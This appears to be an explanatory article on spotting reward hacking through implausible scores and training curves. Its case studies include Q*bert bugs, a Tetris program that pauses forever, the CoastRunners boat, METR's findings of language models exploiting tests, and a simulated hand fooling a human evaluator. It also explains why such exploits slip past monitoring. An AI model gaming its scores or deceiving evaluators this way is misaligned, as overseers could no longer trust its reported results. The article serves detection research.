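# Implausible scores and odd training curves as the first sign of a reward exploit

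## How a strange number leads to an exploit

In machine learning, a reward exploit is behaviour that earns a high score through a flaw in the score, the simulator or the test, without doing the intended task. Most researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the right answers without learning any of the material. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for comparing how well language models detect it, defines it just as broadly, as getting a high measured reward without doing the intended task.

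People sometimes discover a reward exploit by watching the system do something absurd. In other cases, nobody has watched the system yet, and the first sign is a score too good to believe or a training curve that moves when it should not.

### How an optimizer raises a score

Suppose some engineers want a program that drives a cart around a simulated warehouse and delivers parcels to the loading bay. They give the program one point per delivery and use an optimizer, a procedure that repeatedly changes the program to raise its score.

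In reinforcement learning, the program starts out acting more or less at random. As it acts, the simulator returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to more total reward more likely. The program isn't told which actions are right, so it has to find them by trial and error, and an action may not bring reward until much later.

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) name three ingredients of artificial evolution: replication, variation and selection. The computer copies a program, changes the copies at random, and keeps some of them. In engineering, it usually chooses which to keep using a fitness function, a formula that gives each candidate a number. If the programs control delivery carts, for example, those with the most deliveries become the parents of the next generation, and after many generations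 the population may deliver parcels quite well. Fitness plays the same part as reward, so "score" can stand for both.

The term "reward exploit" is used slightly more broadly for language models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, cautions in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model under evaluation receives no reward for its test score. A model that exploits the test presumably learned to do so earlier, in training on similar tasks.

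The score never quite matches what the engineers want. They want the right parcels to reach the bay undamaged and on time, but the simulator can only count something like how often a parcel crosses a light beam at the bay door. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that trains models by reinforcement learning, explains that a reward is always simpler than the intention behind it because it has to be measurable. Lehman and colleagues observe that designers also tend to overestimate how good their measures are. The flaw can lie outside the formula too. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so a bug in the warehouse's simulated physics can make the score diverge from the intention just as a badly placed beam can.

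*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write R for the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, and R̃ for the proxy, the number that the optimizer raises. Every policy (a complete rule for how to act) has an expected total under R and another under R̃. The proxy is unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected total under R̃ can never lower the expected total under R. If R and R̃ rank policies differently, and the optimizer may choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, then the proxy can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. An optimizer can't learn anything from a constant reward, so nearly any useful score can be exploited by some change of policy, though the theorem doesn't establish whether a given optimizer will find that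 change.

Engineers track this on a training curve, a plot of the score or some other measurement against training time or generations. The cart's curve would probably start near zero, climb unevenly as the driving improved, and level off. The curve doesn't show how the cart earned its points, so a climb from 5 deliveries an hour to 40 is as consistent with a trick at the bay door as with better driving.

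Prime Intellect drew the curve of an exploit whose cause the experimenters knew, because they had planted it. They trained a small language model to write short texts under rules that a program could check, such as "exactly five sentences". Without telling the model, they also rewarded it for using the word "silver". With w as the weight of the secret part, the training score was

(1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward.

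At first the word "silver" hardly appeared and the hidden reward stayed flat. Then the share of texts containing the word rose from almost nothing to about half in roughly 20 training steps, and it stayed up. The spread of the hidden reward among answers to the same prompt started close to zero, peaked within two steps of the takeoff, and returned to near zero once nearly every answer contained the word. These curves are very clean because somebody knew what to plot. An engineer who didn't know about "silver" would have had no hidden reward curve to look at. The visible reward might still have given a hint, since the two parts compete, and Prime Intellect recommends looking for another source of reward when the visible part suddenly drops.

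### Trigger and confirmation

Discovering an exploit involves a trigger and a confirmation. The trigger is whatever first makes someone suspect an exploit. The confirmation is the inspection that shows what the exploit is, which may involve watching a video, reading the code, examining the data or running a further test. An anomaly flag is a trigger in which a number or curve departs so far from expectation that a person or program looks for a fault. The working rule behind this, from *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, is to always investigate when you notice that you are confused. Confusion alone doesn't establish that there is an exploit, but it is a reason to look for one.

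Video can do either job, which causes a lot of confusion. Suppose the cart from the earlier example has learned to rock back and forth in the doorway with a single parcel, so that the beam counts a delivery at every pass.

In one version of the story, the score is 41 deliveries an hour, as everyone hoped, and nobody is worried. An engineer who needs a clip for a talk opens the recording and sees the cart rocking in the doorway. Here the video both raises the suspicion of an exploit and more or less confirms it.

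In another version, the engineer reads the overnight log and finds 400 deliveries from a warehouse that holds 60 parcels and can't be restocked. Something must be wrong, so the engineer opens the recording and sees the same trick, with the cart rocking in the doorway. This time the engineer suspected a problem from the delivery count and used the video to confirm it.

Both engineers could truthfully write afterwards that "the video revealed the cart moving back and forth across the beam". Both confirmed the exploit by watching the video, but only the engineer in the first story found it that way. To judge how useful numbers are without video, a reader has to know whether the video led to the discovery or only confirmed it, and published accounts often make that difficult to tell.

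The evidence that confirms an exploit usually survives, for example as a recording or a corrected line of code, but the moment that first raised suspicion may survive only in the researcher's own account. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it is subjective to the experimenter. They also warn of hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome overrate how predictable it was. Prime Intellect adds that much of what the field knows about reward hacking comes from reports written after the fact, in which researchers noticed something off in a deployed model and worked back to the cause. The order in which a write-up mentions things is therefore weak evidence of the order in which they happened. If a paper gives a huge score in its abstract and describes the odd behaviour some pages later, a reader cannot infer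 that the score came first.

An exploit can also begin long before anyone discovers it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a detector that compares only the start and end of training can mistake the point where a shortcut is obvious for the point where it first appeared. In the study's successful cases, an AI agent dated the onset by narrowing down the stretch of training in which the change took place, rather than relying on one suspicious answer.

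### The forms an anomaly flag takes

A strange number can be strange in several ways. With the cart as the example:

- Past a hard bound: 400 deliveries from a store of 60 parcels.
- Far above the past record: 90 deliveries an hour, when no earlier program managed more than 45.
- Perfect too early: full marks in the second generation, on a task that should take hundreds.
- A sudden jump: a curve that lies flat for days and then shoots up within a few updates.
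- Out of line with reference runs: one run soars while comparable runs, differing in a single setting, stay together.
- Movement in a quantity meant to stay constant: the cart's top speed, which the engineers had fixed, creeps upward.
- Unusual spread between repeated evaluations: the same program scores 20 on one test and 300 on the next.

How much a flag proves depends mainly on the kind of limit involved. A hard bound comes from physics or logic, and no legitimate result can exceed it. The engineer who sees 400 deliveries therefore knows there is a fault before opening any files. But the fault may not be an exploit. If the beam is firing on its own while the cart drives correctly, the engineer has found only a broken sensor.

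A soft bound, such as a past record, is one that a legitimate result can pass but probably won't. Its value as a warning sign depends on how often legitimate results pass it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training runs contain an exploit that beats the record. If one in a hundred legitimate runs also beats it, that adds about ten false alarms, and only about half of the flagged runs contain an exploit. If one in a thousand legitimate runs beats it, about ten in eleven flagged runs contain an exploit. In practice, nobody knows these rates precisely, and they change as optimizers improve, because better optimizers break more records legitimately. Even after inspection, the verdict can be a matter of judgement. Krakovna and colleagues place welcome and unwelcome novel solutions on a single spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell them apart.

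The other five forms rest on even weaker expectations, with the partial exception of a quantity that is supposed to stay fixed. If the designers really have fixed it, any movement contradicts the design, much as breaking a hard bound does. If they only believe they have fixed it, the movement shows that they were wrong, which is useful to know but is a different finding.

METR's procedure shows how an evaluator can routinely use suspicious scores to find exploits, and what this method misses. On one set of tasks, where scores could run high, its staff picked out the runs with anomalously high scores and read them by hand. They found exploits in three families of tasks, so they read every run in those families. This revealed far more attempts, because many attempts at an exploit fail and don't produce a high score. The method was useless on another set of tasks. Many of those were simply pass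 or fail, and no score could exceed 1, so a successful exploit looked the same as a legitimate success. For these tasks, METR had a second language model read the transcripts and report anything suspicious.

The high-score flag and the reading model both raised many false alarms, so METR used them only to choose which runs a person should read. METR also compared the two methods on a batch of runs by a single model. Of the five exploits found, the high-score flag caught three and the reading model caught four, with two caught by both. Five is a tiny sample, and nobody knows how many exploits both methods missed. METR thinks its totals may be a significant underestimate.

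### When there is nothing to watch

The documented cases run from 1983 to 2026. Counting them is the only way to tell how often an implausible score or odd training curve led to the discovery of an exploit before anyone had seen odd behaviour on a screen or in a recording. The count can include only cases whose sources record which came first.

Developers can watch simulated robots and video game agents in action, and the standard advice is to do so. *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a checklist from the makers of the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, recommends visualising agents because this will reveal things that the learning curves won't, and its example is an exploit in a video game. That advice assumes there is something to watch, but many current systems produce text, code or numbers, and a program that returns a stolen answer makes no odd movements that a developer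 could notice.

The US standards agency NIST describes AI evaluations as sets of tasks combined with automatic grading functions that assess models at scale, which is why the grading has to capture the evaluator's intent and withstand attempts to game it. Reading the transcript of a run is the closest a person can get to watching it. METR found this easy in some cases, where the model described its strategy outright, but other cases required familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code. Nobody can do that for every run, so evaluators have to choose which runs to read, and the easiest way to choose is by a number.

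Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make a serious case against relying on numbers to detect exploits. Their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argues that classical anomaly detection is inherently insufficient for modern language models. One of their examples is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which many training teams monitor. It measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training began with. It adds up every departure, whatever its direction, so a model can adopt a shortcut such as flattery while the figure barely changes.

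A more basic objection is that a score reduces many different behaviours to one number, so a flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same mark. The score and training curve of such an exploit both look ordinary, and an engineer who waits for a strange number before investigating will miss it.

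## Q*bert: a score of nearly a million

In 2018, three researchers at the University of Freiburg trained programs to play old video games, and one program learned to exploit a bug in Q*bert to score nearly a million points. The published record doesn't establish that the implausible score prompted anyone to investigate, though people often tell the story that way.

Parker Brothers released this version of the game for the Atari 2600 in 1983. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each one, while a snake called Coily gives chase. Arcade History's entry for the cartridge lists 25 points for each cube changed to its final colour, 500 for luring Coily off the pyramid and 3,100 for completing a round. The pyramid has 21 cubes in six rows, so an ordinary round is worth about 3,600 points. At that rate, reaching a million points would take more than 270 rounds.

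### How the programs learned to play

OpenAI had recently trained Atari players with an elaborate kind of evolution strategy, a form of artificial evolution that adds random noise to a long list of numbers and keeps the changes that help. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, asked whether a plain version from the 1970s, which they call canonical, would do as well. Their list of numbers was the roughly 1.7 million weights of a neural network, which took in the last few screen images and chose a joystick action. Each iteration of the training had four steps:

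1. Make 798 copies of the current network and add a different set of random noise to the weights of each.
2. Let every copy play one episode of the game and record its score.
3. Sort the copies by score and keep the noise from the best 50.
4. Shift the current network by a weighted average of those 50 sets of noise, with the best-scoring copy counting most.

In symbols, let θ be the network's weights, σ the size of the noise, and ε₁ to ε₅₀ the noise in the top 50 copies, best first. Then

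new θ = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀),

where wᵢ is proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(i) and the fifty weights add up to 1. The best copy gets about 8.2% of the total, the tenth 3.4% and the fiftieth 0.02%.

Only rank matters in this formula, so a copy that comes first with 981,000 points shifts the network no further than a copy that comes first with 9,000. However, a copy that hits a jackpot is almost certain to come first.

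The team trained three networks on each of eight games, using 400 processors for ten hours. They label this "5 hours" because it equals five hours on 800 processors, and they also saved each network at the equivalent of one hour. Episodes continued after a lost life, so that a program could learn strategies spanning several lives, and stopped after at most 25,000 steps. At four frames per step and 60 frames a second, that is nearly 28 minutes of play. The team tested each trained network on 30 episodes, each starting with up to 30 idle moves, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the scores.

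These are the Q*bert results for the three runs, in order of score. The second method is the Freiburg team's reimplementation of OpenAI's.

| Method and training time | Highest run | Middle run | Lowest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical, 1 hour | 8,000 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 |
| Canonical, 5 hours | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 16,673.3 ± 6.2 | 5,136.7 ± 4,093.9 |
| OpenAI's, 1 hour | 8,275 ± 0 | 1,400 ± 0 | 1,250 ± 0 |
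| OpenAI's, 5 hours | 12,775 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |

### Two bugs in the cartridge

In one exploit, the program stops trying to complete the first round. It waits until Coily is right beside it, then jumps off the pyramid. Coily jumps after it, the program collects the points for the kill, and the cycle starts again.

The video showed Chrabaszcz and colleagues an exploit, but they initially misunderstood how it worked. In February 2018, they thought the program lost a life at each jump and then bought a new one with the points from the kill. But the game awards extra lives for completed rounds, not for points. In the final version of the paper, published later that year, they explained instead that the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. They also noted that the bug was already known.

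Players had known about the bug for at least twelve years. Ze_ro (2006), who ran a weekly high-score contest on the AtariAge forum, banned the "top-jumping bug" after another player warned that it could produce any score without clearing the first board. The BBC's 2018 report on the Freiburg work suggested that no human had ever found the program's tricks, which was wrong about this bug.

The other exploit produced the score of nearly a million. The program completes the first round through a particular sequence of moves, but the game doesn't advance to the second. The platforms blink, the program hops around seemingly at random, and the score climbs rapidly until the episode reaches its time limit.

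The programs had played on an emulator, software that imitates the console, and some AtariAge members suspected the emulator was to blame. In a thread that LS650 (2018) started, one asked whether faulty emulation was more likely than a trick nobody had ever seen. Another tried to move after completing a round and couldn't.

About a month later, a player called gsampson35 repeated the exploit by hand on a real console, so the fault is in the cartridge. gsampson35 explained the method in a thread that mckafka99 (2018) had opened. The player follows the program's route, pauses for a split second when the round ends, and then moves, staying on the bottom two rows. A second player in the thread recognised the bug from years of play. It tended to appear when they tugged on the joystick during the end-of-round bonus with Coily still on the board, and they didn't think they had ever noticed the extra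 points.

Nobody seems to have confirmed the cause. In 2020, a contributor to LS650's thread proposed that Coily sometimes ends the round in a nonexistent seventh row. The game stores the horizontal positions of falling objects row by row, and the timer for the end-of-round bonus comes right after them in memory. Coily's position would keep overwriting the timer, so it would never reach zero. The contributor had not tested this.

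### What the mean and spread reveal

In nine of the twelve results in the table, all 30 episodes ended on the same score, apparently because the idle moves at the start made no difference. A spread of 433,050 is very strange by comparison, and a reader can infer a lot from it without seeing a video.

Every way of scoring in Q*bert is worth a multiple of 25 points, so the only set of 30 scores that fits the run that scored 16,673.3 ± 6.2 is 28 episodes at 16,675 and two at 16,650. The program played almost the same game every time and finished one cube short twice.

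For the run at 263,242, suppose that every episode was either a failure with a low score L or a jackpot with a high score H, and that a share p of the episodes were jackpots. Then

mean = L + p(H − L)

spread = (H − L) × √(p(1 − p)).

In the February version, Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the blinking exploit didn't always work, and that 22 of 30 evaluations of the same network gave a low score. That makes p = 8/30, so √(p(1 − p)) is about 0.442. Dividing the standard deviation, 433,050, by 0.442 gives a gap of about 979,000 between the low score L and the high score H. Subtracting 8/30 of that gap, about 261,000, from the mean gives about 2,100 for L, so H is about 981,000. This is consistent with the researchers' description of the high scores as "close to 1 million".

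The low figure is less certain than the high one. If the eight jackpots had a spread of 100,000, L would be closer to 4,000.

This calculation assumes that the 22 failures belong to the run in the table, which the researchers don't state. It's very likely, though. A single score of 981,000 among 30 episodes raises the mean by nearly 33,000, and the other two canonical runs have means well below that, so neither can include a jackpot. The number of jackpots can also be estimated without using the figure of 22 at all. If failures are worth roughly nothing, the two equations give

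p = 1 / (1 + (spread/mean)²) = 0.27,

or 8.1 episodes in 30. The team did train other networks, with more or fewer than 50 parents, and the remark could in principle refer to one of those. It would be quite a coincidence.

When scores can't be negative, a spread larger than the mean is a useful warning sign because it means at least one episode scored more than double the mean. Scores between zero and double the mean all differ from the mean by no more than the mean itself, so they can't produce a spread that large.

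The same idea gives a stronger bound. Let M be the highest score, m the mean and s the spread. Every score x lies between 0 and M, so x² is at most Mx. Averaging over all the episodes gives s² + m² ≤ Mm, and therefore

M ≥ m + s²/m.

For this run, the right-hand side is 263,242 + 712,395, or about 975,600. The two numbers in the table are enough to prove that at least one episode scored more than 975,000.

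The mean and spread couldn't have proved that it was an exploit, because rare, very high scores from legitimate play affect them in the same way as rare, very high scores from a bug. The same researchers' results for Breakout, a game in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball, include runs of 105.7 ± 158 and 80 ± 143.4. Their best Breakout program had learned to make a hole at one side of the wall and send the ball through it, which is a strong and legitimate strategy, but from some starting conditions it lost quickly with only a few points.

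### Where the exploit could have stayed hidden

The exploit was easy to see in the mean score but would not have shown in the median. The program scored a few thousand points at best in most of the 30 episodes, so its median was probably around 2,000, which would have ranked it last among the six five-hour runs.

The training curve could have missed it too. At each iteration, one processor played two episodes with the current network, and the researchers plotted the result after filtering out noise. If each episode has an 8/30 chance of hitting the jackpot, the chance that both miss is

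(22/30)² = 0.54.

At any given iteration, a curve based on these two episodes has about a 54% chance of showing no sign of the exploit. The chance that exactly one episode triggers it is about 39%, and the chance that both do is about 7%. Before smoothing, the curve would jump between roughly 2,000, 490,000 and 980,000.

The chance of missing the exploit falls quickly over more iterations. If the success rate stayed the same, ten iterations in a row would miss it only about once in 500 times. But the network changes at every iteration, and the exploit may have been less reliable at first or may have appeared only near the end of training.

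Smoothing makes this harder to judge, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't specify the filter. A filter that removes isolated spikes would remove the evidence of the exploit, while one that averages over 20 iterations would turn a single hit into a rise of about 24,000 points, which is large for this game but could be mistaken for a program getting good at it.

Even the displayed score could be misleading, because the console's counter has only five digits and rolls over after 99,999. An episode worth 981,375 points would roll it over nine times and leave 81,375 on the screen. That score would have fallen between fourth place (86,450) and fifth (80,475) in Ze_ro's 2006 contest, which ordinary players entered from home. Players in the contest thread already knew about the rollover, and one advised checking the colours of the cubes to tell how far a game had gone. The Freiburg software must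 have added up the points as they came in, since displayed scores of at most 99,999 could not average 263,242.

In other games, a score rollover has made good play look broken. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes an emulator fault that gives the program a reward of minus one million when its score reaches a million. In Asterix, the scores climbed to a million and then collapsed to random values between zero and a million, although the program was playing almost perfectly. The same fault affected Video Pinball and Defender. The Asterix curve would have been a good anomaly flag, but the cause was faulty scorekeeping rather than anything the program did wrong.

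### The earlier record

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), which came out four months before the Freiburg results, lists a score of 572,510 for Q*bert. Yet people usually describe the exploit as raising the record for programs from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The lower figure is close to the 23,784 that the same table gives for an earlier method called C51.

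That table compares two variants of a new learning method, which differ only in how they treat small prediction errors. One scored 26,646 and the other 572,510, more than twenty times as much. The text around the table doesn't comment on the gap, and the paper doesn't explain it. The second variant may have found the blinking platforms, the baiting trick, or something else.

The huge score also put its variant ahead in the average over 57 games, at 915% of human performance against 881%. That variant's advantage in Q*bert added about 72 percentage points to its average, so the other variant would have led if the two had tied in that game.

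Human players have also scored more than a million points, so a million was only a soft limit on plausible scores. Ze_ro's 2006 post lists the top two scores recorded by Twin Galaxies, an organisation that keeps video game records, as 2,161,000 and 1,000,050, with third place at 196,475. The time limit makes such a score much harder to reach. To earn 981,000 points in 25,000 steps without an exploit, the program would have to clear about 270 rounds at roughly six seconds each, and each round involves 21 cubes, the enemies and the bonus countdown. This calculation would have been a strong reason to watch the recording.

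### Whether anyone noticed the score first

Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't report doing that sum or being surprised by the score. Both versions of their paper describe the exploits in a section on qualitative analysis, which opens with "visual inspection" of what the programs had learned and covers six games. In Seaquest, the program dives to the bottom of the sea, shoots left and right, and runs out of oxygen. In Enduro, it keeps a racing car in the middle of the road and bounces off its rivals. Neither program had a remarkable score, so the team was evidently also watching programs that scored ordinarily. They could have found the blinking platforms the same way, without suspecting anything beforehand.

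Some evidence points the other way. The researchers list the discovery of bugs that gave "unprecedented high scores" among their main contributions, so they knew how unusual the scores were by the time they wrote the paper. Someone also checked the individual evaluations closely enough to count 22 low scores. And a recording of one randomly chosen episode would have missed the exploit 73% of the time, so whoever made the video was lucky, recorded several episodes, or picked one with a high score. But the researchers could have done any of this after they knew about the bug, including choosing a clip that showed it.

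The baiting trick is even harder to trace in the numbers, because the researchers don't link it to any particular run or score. At 500 points a kill, reaching 981,000 would take nearly 2,000 kills, or one every 13 steps, so the trick can't plausibly account for the near-million scores. The researchers seem more likely to have found it by watching the program play.

Press coverage doesn't settle the question. The BBC quoted the researchers from their paper and did not report how they had noticed either bug. The new quotation in its story came from Warren Davis, who had worked on the original arcade game but didn't know the Atari version's code. He said "This certainly doesn't look right", reacting to how the game looked rather than to the score.

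The blinking platforms therefore belong under "trigger unknown" in a count of how people discovered exploits. The near-million score would have been a very good sign of an anomaly, and it may have been what alerted the researchers, but they mention only looking.

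## Tetris: a game paused forever, and other exploits found by watching

In 2013, a program by the computer scientist Tom Murphy played Nintendo's version of Tetris very badly. It piled up pieces until they almost reached the top, paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and left it paused. Murphy reported no surprising score, though people often tell this story alongside Q*bert as an example of a program gaming its score.

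Murphy presented *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013) at a humorous conference on April Fools' Day, with an assurance that the work was entirely real. He had built two programs for the Nintendo Entertainment System. The first works out what "winning" means from a recording of a person playing, and the second searches for the button presses that "win" the most (Murphy, *Learnfun and Playfun*).

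### How learnfun works out the goal

The console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and games usually keep important facts in fixed places. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the current world, and a third the level within that world. Learnfun reads only these bytes, not the picture or the sound, and relies on the assumption that winning always makes something in memory go up.

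One byte is often too little to describe progress. The level after World 1-4 is World 2-1, so the level number falls from 4 to 1 when the player advances. Murphy therefore used lexicographic orderings, which compare lists of numbers the way a dictionary compares words. The first entry decides, and later entries matter only when the earlier ones are tied. For a world w and a level ℓ,

⟨w₁, ℓ₁⟩ < ⟨w₂, ℓ₂⟩ if w₁ < w₂, or if w₁ = w₂ and ℓ₁ < ℓ₂.

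By this rule, 2-1 is further than 1-4. It also handles a score too large for one byte, if the byte for the most significant digits comes first.

To build an ordering, learnfun starts with an empty list and adds memory locations one at a time, choosing at random among those that meet two conditions. The ordering must never go down from one snapshot of the recording to the next. Each new location must also go up at least once while all the locations before it are tied, which excludes bytes that never change. The list is complete when no other location qualifies.

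Applied to a whole recording, the first condition would exclude some useful quantities, such as Mario's horizontal position, which drops whenever he backs away from an obstacle. So learnfun makes 50 orderings from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and others from snapshots spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 frames apart. (The console draws about 60 frames a second.)

Learnfun then weights the orderings. It sorts all the values that an ordering took during the recording and gives each snapshot a fraction between 0 and 1, according to its place in that list. The weight is

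fraction at the end − fraction at the start,

or zero if that is negative. An ordering that climbs steadily from its lowest value to its highest gets a weight close to 1.

A counter that goes up every frame, whatever the player does, scores very well under this formula because it climbs more steadily than any measure of skill. Murphy plotted the orderings that learnfun produced for Tetris, and some appear to be frame counters, rising smoothly through the entire recording, including the menus.

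### How playfun chooses buttons

Playfun runs the game on an emulator, so it can save the state of the game, try some button presses, and go back. It keeps 40 "futures", which are planned sequences of presses lasting between 50 and 800 frames, or up to about 13 seconds. It assembles most of them from ten-frame snippets of the human recording. Each round has four steps:

1. Take the first ten frames of each future as a possible next move.
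2. Try each move followed by each of the futures, and check which orderings have gone up by the end.
3. Commit to the move with the largest total gains.
4. Discard the futures that did worst, replace some with altered copies of the best, and extend the rest.

With 40 moves and 40 futures, the program ran up to 1,600 short simulations to choose each sixth of a second of play. Sixteen seconds of play took about an hour. To save time, Murphy had switched off most of the code that draws the picture. The program produced a file of button presses, which he could replay on the emulator to see what had happened.

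### Why pausing can look like progress

The start button pauses the game, and it was available to playfun only because Murphy had pressed it in his recordings to get through the opening menus.

Pausing first proved useful in Bubble Bobble, a game in which small dinosaurs trap monsters in bubbles. On its last life, playfun paused for about a thousand frames, or nearly 17 seconds, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. Murphy thinks that all its futures were bad at that point, and that pausing let it try new ones until it found a good one. Murphy also suggests that a pause probably registers as modest progress in the search, because some bytes keep advancing while the game is paused, such as the music cursor, which marks the current place in the soundtrack.

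Murphy offers this explanation only for Bubble Bobble, but it would work for Tetris too. Suppose the stack is one piece from the top. If play continues, nearly every future soon reaches game over, where quantities such as the score presumably stop rising or reset. If playfun pauses, the piece doesn't land, so no future reaches game over unless it includes another press of start, and any counter still running adds a small gain. Ten frames later the choice is the same, and resuming is still worse. A lucky sequence of presses could rescue the player in Bubble Bobble, but there was probably no such sequence in Tetris with a full stack, so resuming never became the better move.

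The running counters probably matter here, because playfun ranks moves by their gains, and there would be none if the memory were completely frozen. Murphy didn't check whether any of the counters in his Tetris orderings run during a pause. However, trapmix21's NES Tetris "Pause Manipulation Showcase" (2021) shows that a player can get the next piece they want by pausing for the right number of frames, which suggests that some of the game's memory keeps changing while paused.

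Murphy had already run into a simpler version of the problem. During development, the search sometimes filled up with futures that pressed no buttons, because waiting also advances the frame counters and the music cursor. He capped the weight of any one snippet and kept some futures completely random. But a cap on repetition does little to prevent pausing, because pausing takes only one button press.

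### The numbers that could have flagged the pause

Murphy reports neither the points on the screen in the Tetris game nor the value of the weighted orderings that playfun was built to raise. The only result he gives is that playfun cleared zero lines. Otherwise he describes the play, from several seconds of hopping in and out of the menus to the final pause, and includes a picture of the almost full board.

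That reads like something written after watching a replay. This is an inference, because Murphy doesn't describe when he first noticed the pause, but his account of Bubble Bobble supports it. He stopped the search on that game partly because it "was getting pretty pausey", which describes how the game looked.

The number of cleared lines would have been a weak sign of the exploit. The program, playfun, cleared none, but so would any program that drops pieces carelessly, and Murphy judged playfun's placement to be worse than random. An engineer who saw the zero could have correctly blamed the stacking and never learned about the pause.

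Counting the frames without a change on the board would have been a much better check. In normal play a piece falls at least one row every second or so, even if the player does nothing. If the board has not changed for ten seconds, the game must be paused, finished or in a menu, and a program could detect this automatically. A similar check would also have caught the 17-second pause in Bubble Bobble, though somebody would have had to watch the recording to learn that this pause led to good play.

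Plotting each ordering during playfun's own game might also have helped. In Murphy's plot of the human recording, some orderings seem to jump whenever a piece lands. During the pause, those orderings would have stayed flat while any counters still running kept climbing.

These are all signs of failure or inactivity, so a search for suspiciously high scores would have missed them. The pause would have produced an implausibly high number only if someone had measured how long the program survived. Because a paused game never ends, the survival time would have risen for as long as the computer kept running, far beyond what a player who clears no lines could reach.

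### The boat that circled for points

Three years later, OpenAI trained a program by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course, though most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. According to Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so it had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

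The program found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat hits them. It drove in a wide circle, timed to reach each target just as the target reappeared. Along the way it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

This program scored only 1.2 times the human average, which would hardly make anyone suspicious. The Q*bert program's best scores, by comparison, were around forty times the record usually quoted for earlier programs. Beating people was also the goal of the research, so this score would have looked like a modest success on a benchmark chart. When Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, brought up the effort to teach computers to play at a superhuman level, Amodei replied that DeepMind had done this with Atari games and that OpenAI was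 extending it to any game on the internet.

The post does contain a stronger test, which is that the program scored higher than a boat can by completing the course in the normal way. If the engineers had worked out that maximum beforehand, a score even 1 percent above it would have proved that the boat was doing something other than ordinary racing. OpenAI doesn't explain how or when anyone worked it out.

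Counting finished races would have been an even simpler check. A racing program with an excellent score and no finishes obviously needs a closer look. As in Tetris, the sign of a problem would have been a zero in a measure other than the score.

The post calls the behaviour unexpected but doesn't explain how anyone noticed it. Amodei didn't explain this either when he retold the story to Wiblin the following year. He focused on why the result made sense, saying that circling was "the correct solution" for a program whose goal was points, and that people can look at a reward, think they know what it means, and be wrong about the behaviour it leads to. The best evidence about the discovery comes from what Amodei later told the writer Brian Christian. Christian describes Amodei watching the burning boat go round and round, and quotes him recalling that he "eventually looked at the reward". The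 recollection is short, and "the reward" could mean the scoring rule rather than the total, but either way Amodei seems to have noticed the boat's strange behaviour first.

A later retelling changes the cause slightly. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, meaning an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal, and write that the agent "was given" it. In OpenAI's account the points were simply the game's own score. The idea of shaping does explain why circling paid, though. A safe kind of shaping reward is "potential-based". In its simplest form, the designer gives every position s a value Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and the reward for moving from s to s′ is

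Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

These differences add up to zero around any closed loop, because the boat loses on the return what it earned on the way out. The reappearing targets broke this rule, since the boat kept the points it earned on every lap of the lagoon.

### What watching can miss

Watching an agent can reveal an exploit that its score doesn't. In one example that Krakovna and colleagues collected, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm instead turned the red brick upside down, which put the bottom face on top. If the two bricks were the same size, that face ended up about as high as it would have in a proper stack, so the exploit could have earned roughly the same score as stacking the bricks. A glance at the video is enough to see that the red brick is upside down and not on the blue one.

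But an optimizer can also learn to exploit the person who is watching. Amodei described to Wiblin a method in which a person repeatedly picks the better of two short clips of a program's behaviour, while a second program learns to predict those choices and supplies the reward. Krakovna and colleagues recount an experiment with this method in which a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the evaluator into thinking it was holding the object. More clips from the same camera would have had the same problem, but a second camera or simulator data on whether the hand was touching the object could have exposed the trick.

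Even when the behaviour is plainly wrong, the recording may not reveal why. In World 1-2 of Super Mario Bros., playfun kept jumping onto a ledge to collect four coins and then stayed in the dead end until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends on this level, mostly trying to improve the search, but the fault that mattered was in learnfun's weights. The code treated the fraction at the start of the recording as zero, so an ordering that fell from 0.9 to 0.5 got a weight of 0.5 when it should have got nothing. He noticed the mistake only when he wrote out the formula for his paper. After he fixed it, Mario collected the coins, jumped back down and finished the level.

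## Simulated creatures and robots that broke their physics

Physically impossible measurements should be a good sign of an exploit in a simulated robot, because physics puts hard limits on what a robot can do. It can't gain energy from nowhere, and its motors can lift it only so far. But a simulator only approximates physics, and an optimizer can raise its score by exploiting the simulator's errors.

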